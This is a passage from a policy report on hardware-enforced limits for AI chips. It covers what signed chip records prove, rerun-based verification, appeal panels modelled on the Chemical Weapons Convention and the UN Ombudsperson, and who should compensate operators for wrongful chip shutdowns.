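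A valid digital signature shows that the signer had a particular private key and that nobody has altered the record since. If the key has never left one chip, the record came from that chip. But a broken meter can produce a false count with a valid signature. The entries below are inferences from the published designs.

| Signed record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Count of operations | How many operations the chip recorded | Whether they were AI training, or repeated work after a crash |
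| Receipts for a finished model | How much recorded computation went into it | Whether the operator trained another model elsewhere |
| Quick reply to a location check | That the chip was near the server | Who was using it |
| Slow reply to a location check | That the check did not confirm the location | Whether the chip was anywhere forbidden |
| Tamper alarm | That a sensor passed its limit | Whether an attack, a repair or heat caused it |
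| Firmware version | Which code the chip reported | Whether that code had a fault |

Some records are therefore much better evidence of an operator's innocence than of guilt. Even so, a clean record can't rule out every violation. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could split a large training run into many small ones, each below the cap. To detect this, inspectors would have to compare records from many sites, and undeclared chips would leave no record.

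The records must also be credible to governments that don't trust the manufacturer. Chinese and American officials might each suspect the other country's chip makers of keeping copies of the private keys and inventing entries. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest open-source designs for the secure processor and its enclosure, which each side could examine. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory had followed the designs.

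Rerunning part of the work, which the draft lists among its verification methods, would give the university better evidence. Suppose the university saved a checkpoint every six hours, and its chips signed a fingerprint of each one (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file). Inspectors could load one checkpoint, run the simulation for six hours and compare the result with the next checkpoint. On 1,000 chips this would cost about $16,000. If the whole job had really been a training run, almost any segment the inspectors chose should reveal it.

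A smaller deception would be harder to find. Suppose 12 of the 120 segments in a month hid AI training totaling about 10^23 FLOP, enough to require approval. Rerunning ten randomly chosen segments would catch at least one of the 12 about two times in three and cost $164,000. Rerunning honestly reported work can also give slightly different results because of rounding, so the parties would have to agree beforehand on how close a match must be.

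### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member country request a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory. Under Article IX, its 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes the votes of three quarters of the Council, or 31 members, and neither the requesting country nor the accused country may take part. If both sit on the Council, nine abstentions among the other 39 members are enough to let the inspection go ahead.

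The accused country therefore can't veto the inspection, and delay works against it because the inspection goes ahead by default. Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on this procedure, but theirs go ahead only if the council agrees by consensus, so the United States or China could block any inspection on its own soil. They also halved the Convention's ten-day limit for answering a request for clarification, because AI moves faster.

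The Convention is weaker evidence than it looks because no country requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years, which left the 12-hour vote untested. Governments may have hesitated to make such a serious accusation in public. A chip that stops automatically would raise suspicion whether or not any government wanted to make an accusation, so the procedure would probably be used far more often.

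### The UN Ombudsperson

The UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and groups that it links to ISIL (Islamic State) or Al-Qaida. Governments must freeze their assets and restrict their travel. A committee of the Council's members decides whom to list without hearing from them first. A listed person can then petition an Ombudsperson, who investigates and sends the committee a recommendation. This is the closer precedent for a private operator because petitioners can act for themselves without their government's support.

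*Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reports that the Ombudsperson's office had accepted 111 petitions by 26 September 2024. Of the 102 that had gone through the whole process, the committee granted 71 and denied 31, a success rate of 70%. An earlier report to the UN Security Council (2021) counted 65 successes in 88 cases, or 74%. Only six of the next 14 petitions succeeded, so the rate seems to have fallen, though 14 cases are too few to establish a trend.

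The Ombudsperson considers whether there is enough reason to list someone now and does not review the original decision. Someone who left a terrorist group years ago could succeed even if the listing was once correct, so the 70% doesn't mean that the committee wrongly listed 70% of petitioners. A chip panel should decide both whether to restart the chips and whether the trigger was right at the time, because engineers need to know that a sensor failed before they can fix it.

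The process is far too slow for chips. The case of Yassine Chekkouri, whom the committee removed from the list in August 2024, took 14 months:

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Collecting information from governments | 6 months |
| Dialogue with the petitioner and writing the report | 4 months |
| Waiting to present the report to the committee | 2 months |
| Waiting for the committee's decision | 2 months |

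The same wait would cost the company with 10,000 chips about $280 million. Much of the time goes on correspondence with governments, and in two cases that ended in mid-2024, seven countries never replied. A chip panel could start with the chip's log and shouldn't need six months to collect evidence.

The Ombudsperson's powers are limited, but the committee's voting rules strengthen them. Since 2011, a recommendation to remove someone from the list has taken effect after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep the person on it, or a member asks for the question to go to the full Security Council. One country can't block a removal in the committee by refusing to agree, although a permanent member could veto it in the full Council.

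Such a default is useful because the Council has trouble agreeing even on routine matters. The committee had no chair in February 2026, as the title of the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 3 February 2026 from the President of the Security Council* (2026) shows, though it still removed the Al-Nusrah Front, a Syrian group, from the list that month. In August, Council members still had not agreed who would chair its committees that year, according to Security Council Report (2026), an organisation that follows the Council's work.

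Malanjum also reports that the office still lacks full autonomy from the UN Secretariat and has no deputy to protect its staff when the post of Ombudsperson is vacant. The UN's cash shortage has made it harder to arrange interviews with petitioners, and Malanjum considers these interviews critical for judging petitioners' credibility.

### Designing a panel for chips

A panel could have five members, drawn by lot from a list that all the treaty's parties had approved in advance, much as the draft's technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors. If the parties instead approved members for each case, a government could keep rejecting names while the dispute continued. Nationals of the accused and accusing countries should not serve on the panel, just as those countries can't vote under the Convention.

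The panel would need a few engineers of its own, because the coalition's technical body, though it would know the monitoring equipment best, would be judging its own sensors. The members of the Executive Council would fund the technical body and could dismiss its head. If panel members' jobs depended on the United States and China in the same way, they would find it hard to rule against either country. Fixed terms and a budget agreed several years ahead would give them some protection.

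Agreements on access to secret information have to be in place before the first dispute. The Ombudsperson's office has 22 agreements or arrangements for seeing classified information, and Malanjum recommends signing them early because there is too little time once a case is under way. For chips, such agreements should cover the manufacturer's code, the raw sensor readings and the operator's logs. Engineers could read these in the data centre without taking copies away. The operator should at least get a redacted version of the panel's report, as the Ombudsperson's petitioners have since June 2024.

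As in a national appeal, the burden of proof should fall on the body that runs the limit. In Malanjum's view, once a petitioner has given reasons for removal, the countries that want to keep the listing must answer them. The same rule would suit chips, but the operator or its government may control evidence that nobody else can reach. If either refuses to let inspectors in, the panel should be free to count the refusal against it. A reasonable suspicion might justify keeping a large cluster off for another day, but a finding that a country broke the treaty should need much stronger proof.

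The panel could make a first decision within 24 hours and a full one within the five days set by the draft. Five days of idle chips would cost the university about $330,000. To restart chips in the meantime, the panel must be able to authorise a temporary licence, perhaps by holding a share of a split key. Otherwise it could only advise the governments that hold the keys.

If the panel can't reach a decision, the accusing country gains from the delay when the chips stay off, and the operator's government gains when they restart automatically. Under the draft, if the technical body changes a compute threshold in an emergency, the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A stop could lapse in the same way after a day or two, at least for small clusters. The hospital's 64 chips would need well over a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, so restarting them would carry little risk.

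For large clusters, a compromise would be to restart the chips with slow connections between them. Scher and colleagues note that current training methods need much faster connections than running a finished model does. The company could therefore keep serving its existing customers but would find it hard to train a new model. Newer training methods that need less communication weaken this safeguard. The university would gain little, because the chips in a large simulation also have to exchange data constantly. It would do better under a rule that let the panel's engineers release its chips without further approval as soon as a rerun matched.

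## Who should pay for the lost work?

An operator that wins its appeal gets its chips running again but doesn't get back the time it lost. Nobody is known to have paid compensation for an AI chip that a hardware limit stopped by mistake. This section draws on general liability law, common contract terms, a US model law on disabling software, two arms-control treaties and some arithmetic.

### Who would pay today

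In most cases the operator would bear the loss. If a faulty firmware update stopped its chips, the operator might seek compensation from the chipmaker. But suppliers of data-centre equipment commonly use sales contracts that exclude lost profits and cap other claims, and American courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. The company with 10,000 chips could expect a repair, but probably not $4.6 million for a week of idle chips. An operator that rents its chips would typically get a credit on its bill.

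Insurance might not cover much of the loss. Ordinary business-interruption policies usually require physical damage, such as a fire. Cyber policies can cover a software failure, but often only after a waiting period of several hours. Many policies also exclude losses caused by a government order, and an insurer could argue that this exclusion applies when a chip stops for lack of a government licence.

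Under sovereign immunity, people can sue the US government only where Congress has allowed it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some claims for officials' negligence, but it excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, even if the official abused that discretion. Deciding how much evidence justifies a stop probably involves such judgement. An operator would have a better case if an official had confused two serial numbers, although many states don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. The Act also excludes claims arising in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to any injury suffered abroad, even if officials made the mistake in the United States. Limits tied to export controls would mostly stop chips abroad, so this exclusion alone could defeat most claims.

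Operators could also seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Courts seldom treat a temporary restriction as a taking. They consider the size of the loss and what the owner could reasonably have expected, and a buyer who knew the chip needed a licence can't easily claim to be surprised when it stops. A permanent loss is a stronger case. In *Yancey v. United States* (1990), a federal appeals court upheld compensation for turkey farmers who had sold a healthy breeding flock for slaughter because of a bird-flu quarantine. An innocent operator whose chips had blown their fuses might make a similar argument if it could show that the government was responsible for the tamper response.

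EU law is more open to such claims in principle. The EU must compensate for damage that its institutions cause, but the claimant has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, as well as actual damage and a direct causal link. An honest mistake may not be serious enough, and even a clear mistake may bring little compensation. In 2014 the EU's General Court awarded the Iranian company Safa Nicu Sepahan €50,000 for harm to its reputation after the EU wrongly put it on a sanctions list, but rejected its much larger claim for lost business.

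The American bills described earlier would not change this. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, provides no compensation for a mistaken order, though it excuses a developer's technical violation if it is corrected within 30 days. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the report need not mention what the order cost. An early draft of the Chip Security Act prohibited features that disable chips "without due process", according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. That might have entitled an operator to a hearing, but not necessarily to compensation.

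### What each payer would have reason to do

The advantage of leaving the loss with the operator is that it will then save checkpoints and arrange backups. Other payers would have different incentives.

| Who pays | What this encourages | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Checkpoints, spare chips and backup services | The issuer has little reason to avoid mistakes |
| Operator's insurer | The same precautions, if they lower the premium | Insurers may refuse to cover a fault that stops thousands of customers at once |
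| Chipmaker | Reliable sensors and well-tested updates | It can't prevent the issuer's mistakes, and may make sensors too insensitive |
| Issuer | Accurate records and fast reviews | It may hesitate to stop a real violator |
| State that demanded the stop | Fewer weak accusations | The cost deters poor states more than rich ones |
| Fund paid for by a levy on chips | Quick payment without a lawsuit | A flat levy gives nobody a reason to reduce errors |

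The issuer's incentives are the hardest to get right. The earlier rule was to stop the chips when p, the probability of a violation, exceeds C/(C + H), with C the cost of a wrongful stop and H the harm from a violator left running. An issuer that considers only its own costs will use a different threshold. Suppose it pays a share k of C, and suffers a share m of H through blame or direct damage. It will then stop the chips when

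p > kC/(kC + mH).

If k is zero, the slightest suspicion is enough for the issuer to act. If C and H are equal, the right threshold is 50%, but an issuer that pays all of C and suffers only a tenth of H will wait until it is 91% sure. It would use the right threshold if it paid only a tenth of C.

Nobody can measure m, and it may well be high. An official who fails to stop a dangerous training run could lose their career, which is a reason to make the issuer pay a large share. But under the formula, the issuer doesn't have to pay the same amount that the operator receives. A fund could pay the operator promptly and then recover part of the money from the issuer.

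That recovery would have to come out of the issuer's own budget. The US government pays most court judgments against it from a general Treasury account called the Judgment Fund, so the agency that made the mistake may hardly notice the cost.

### The American law on disabling software

The nearest thing to a compensation rule for remote shutdowns is section 816 of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA), a model law that states could adopt. It covers "electronic self-help", in which a software vendor cancels a customer's licence for breach of contract and then disables the software electronically. *Limitations on electronic self-help*, the version still in force in the Code of Virginia, forbids this for mass-market software. For other software, the customer must have separately agreed to the clause allowing it, and the vendor must give 45 days' notice and explain the alleged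 breach.

If the vendor breaks these rules, the customer can recover its direct losses and related expenses. It can also recover consequential damages, which usually include lost profits, in any of three situations:

- the customer warned the vendor during the notice period about the kind and size of loss it would suffer;
- the vendor had reason to know that the shutdown might seriously harm public health, safety or the public interest;
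- the vendor gave no notice.

In these situations the customer can claim these damages even if the contract excludes them. This would be a large change for chips, because contracts are the main reason a chipmaker wouldn't have to pay for lost profits. The warning requirement is also sensible, because a vendor that knows a shutdown will cost its customer $2 million a day can decide whether an unpaid bill justifies the shutdown.

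However, a companion section is closer to how offline licensing works, and it favours the vendor. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic regulation of performance* covers "automatic restraints", such as code that stops a program after a set time or number of uses. A vendor that uses one within the rules is not liable for any resulting loss, and refusing to reverse the restraint's effect doesn't count as electronic self-help. A chip that halts when its usage allowance runs out closely resembles such a program. If a legislature copied both sections for chips, an issuer might owe damages for sending an "off" command but nothing for wrongly withholding a renewal, even though the operator's loss would be the same. A chip law should base compensation on whether the stop was a false trigger, whatever mechanism caused it.

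The companion section does not authorise a restraint that keeps customers from their own information, a limit that would be worth copying. Under a similar rule for chips, an issuer could stop a chip but would have no protection if the stop also locked the operator out of its model or research data.

UCITA covers software and other computer information, and neither section was meant for a regulator enforcing a safety rule. The drafters intended it for all fifty states, but only Maryland and Virginia passed it, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Adopts Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act*. By 2002, three other states had passed laws to protect their own residents and companies from it, as WilmerHale's *Proposed Uniform State Licensing Law Is Losing Ground* reported. No customer seems to have won damages under section 816 in a published case, so nobody knows how a court would calculate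 them.

Even the notice period was controversial. ACC, an association of company lawyers, argued that the original 15 days might not give a customer enough time to find a lawyer, file papers and get a court ruling. Maryland Commercial Law allowed 30 days and gave the customer a chance to correct the breach. Thirty days' notice would be far too long for a large cluster, since 10,000 chips could finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about a month. But there is no good reason to stop the chips without warning in a dispute over an unpaid fee or an out-of-date ownership record.

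### What the treaties charge for

International agreements take a narrower approach, in which a state can be charged for abusing its right to demand an inspection. Under *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Chemical Weapons Convention's article on challenge inspections, the Executive Council reviews each inspection afterwards. If it finds abuse, it must consider whether the requesting state should bear "any of the financial implications". The article doesn't define these implications or set an amount.

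The nuclear test ban treaty is more specific (Centre for International Law, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). If the treaty's Executive Council rejects an inspection request, or ends an inspection, because the request was frivolous or abusive, it may make the requesting state pay for the preparations of the Technical Secretariat, which organises inspections. It may also suspend the state's right to request inspections or to sit on the Council. These suspensions are useful because a rich government might not care about the bill.

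No state has ever paid under either clause. The OPCW, which carries out the chemical weapons treaty, had received no request for a challenge inspection by July 2025 (OPCW, *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection*, 2025). States can't request inspections under the test ban treaty until it enters into force (CTBTO, *On-site inspection*), and it had not done so as of September 2026 (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

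These clauses would do little for an innocent chip operator, because they punish bad faith and most false triggers would probably be honest mistakes. Neither clause mentions the inspected operator's losses, although the test ban treaty's list of measures is open-ended, so the Council could perhaps add compensation. An agreement on AI chips could keep the penalties for abusive accusations and pay operators from a separate fund. A government with a genuine suspicion could then raise it without risking a large bill, and the operator would be paid whether or not anyone had acted in bad faith.

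### A week's loss under three rules

Suppose a faulty update stops the company's 10,000 chips for a week during a training run, and the company has a recent checkpoint. The company loses 1.68 million chip-hours, worth $4.6 million. Suppose also that the finished model would earn $10 million a week after running costs, until a rival's better model replaces it on a fixed date. Finishing a week late therefore costs the company another $10 million.

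| Rule | Company receives | Company still loses |
|---|---|---|
| No compensation | Nothing | $14.6 million |
| Replacement compute time | $4.6 million, or 1.68 million chip-hours | $10 million |
| Full lost profit | $14.6 million | Nothing |

Full compensation looks fairest to the company, but the $10 million is a guess about a model that doesn't exist yet. The company would have an incentive to exaggerate it, and the payer would have to hire experts to dispute it. The price of chip time is much easier to check. Paying only that price makes the most sense if most of the lost profit goes to a competitor, because society then loses less than the company does.

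Compensating the company in chip time could also prevent some of the lost profit. If it got 10,000 extra chips for the week after the restart, and its software could use all 20,000 efficiently, it would finish on time. Cash might not be enough to catch up, because 1.68 million chip-hours would cost between $11.6 million and $24 million at the big cloud companies' September prices, and the same faulty update might have stopped the cloud companies' chips too.

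The company should still have a reason to save its work. If it was stopped on the 20th day without a saved checkpoint, it would lose a further $13 million of computation. A reasonable rule would repay at most six hours of lost work, or $164,000, and the company would bear the rest. It should probably get nothing for brief interruptions, which cost a well-prepared company only a few thousand dollars, because the paperwork could cost more than the claim.

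If the payer compensated owners at a fixed price, an owner with chips that nobody wants to rent would make money from a wrongful stop, and might be slow to report a faulty sensor. To avoid this, the payer could check the logs and pay only for as many hours as the chips had typically run in the previous month.

### How large would the levy be?

Let r be the average number of wrongful stops per chip per year, t the length of a stop in hours, and v the amount paid per chip-hour. Before administrative costs, the fund needs a yearly levy per chip of

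r × t × v.

If a chip is stopped for one week every ten years, as in an earlier example, r is 0.1. At $2.74 an hour, the levy is 0.1 × 168 × $2.74, or $46 a year, which is about 0.2% of the $24,000 it would cost to rent the chip for the year. Isolated false triggers, at one in a million per chip-day, would add only about $1 even if the fund paid for every brief interruption.

| How often each chip is wrongly stopped for a week | Levy for replacement time | Levy for full lost profit |
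|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | $4.60 a year | $15 a year |
| Once in 10 years | $46 a year | $146 a year |
| Once a year | $460 a year | $1,460 a year |

The last column applies the company's lost profit per chip to every operator, which surely overstates the loss for most. The error rate, which nobody knows, matters more than either price. A regulator could start with the middle rate and adjust the levy each year as claims come in.

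Even at the middle rate, errors could cost more than the checks that cause them. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers for location verification would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Across a million chips, that is $2.50 to $12.50 per chip, well below the $46 for errors. If someone later used the location checks to lock chips, a budget for the servers alone would leave out most of the cost.

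A fund could also run out of money. With a million chips it would collect $46 million a year, but one bad update that stopped all of them for a week would cost $460 million. If this happened at the end of the third year, the fund would have at most $138 million and could pay about 30 cents for every dollar owed. It would need a government loan, or a rule that paid small operators first, such as the hospital and the university, whose claims would be small.

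A flat levy would charge a careful chipmaker as much as a careless one. Workers' compensation insurance in the United States avoids a similar problem by charging many employers more if their staff have had more accidents. A chip fund could raise the levy on chip models whose sensors often misfire, and bill the issuer when the issuer's records were wrong. The fund would need fault logs that show the cause of each stop.

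The fund should pay as soon as a review finds that the operator broke no rule, whether or not anyone was careless. Some false triggers would be nobody's fault, because even a test that works as designed will flag some innocent operators. If the fund paid only for negligence, those operators would get nothing, even though they lost work because of a system meant to protect everyone.

### Harm that money does not repair

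If the hospital's service stops and a radiologist reads an urgent scan too late, the patient may suffer a permanent injury. Compensation could pay for care but couldn't undo the damage, and the patient might struggle to get it. They would have to prove that an earlier reading would have changed the outcome, which is often difficult after a stroke. They would most likely sue the hospital for having no adequate backup, because immunity would often protect the issuer and the patient has no contract with the chipmaker.

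Paying only for chip time could even make such harm more likely. A wrongful week-long stop would cost the issuer $29,000 at the hospital and $4.6 million at the company, so an issuer trying to save money would be less careful with the hospital. US agencies often value preventing one death at around $13 million when they assess new regulations. At that value, the risk to patients outweighs the hospital's chip rent if the stop has more than about a one in 450 chance of killing someone.

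For this kind of harm, prohibiting the shutdown makes more sense than charging for it. Section 816 bars a vendor from disabling software, even after proper notice, if it has reason to know that doing so will cause substantial harm to public health or safety. A court can also block the shutdown if the vendor didn't know of the danger. A chip law could use the same test for small clusters, with an exception for a confirmed and more serious danger. If the hospital had registered its service in advance for the emergency override, the issuer could not later claim that it didn't know patients depended on the chips.

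Some of the levy could also go towards preventing harm. If the fund paid for the hospital's extra staff from the first hour, at about $25,000 a day, the hospital could call them in at once instead of waiting to see how long the stop would last. That would protect patients better than a larger payment a year later.

A damaged reputation needs a remedy other than money. A university whose chips stop on suspicion of illegal AI training could lose partners and grants before anyone examines the sensor, much as the workshop SPS was blamed for the stalled Polish trains. The issuer should publish a correction wherever it announced the suspicion, and tell any foreign government that received the alarm. This costs almost nothing, and having to admit mistakes in public may make the issuer more careful than having to pay for them alone.
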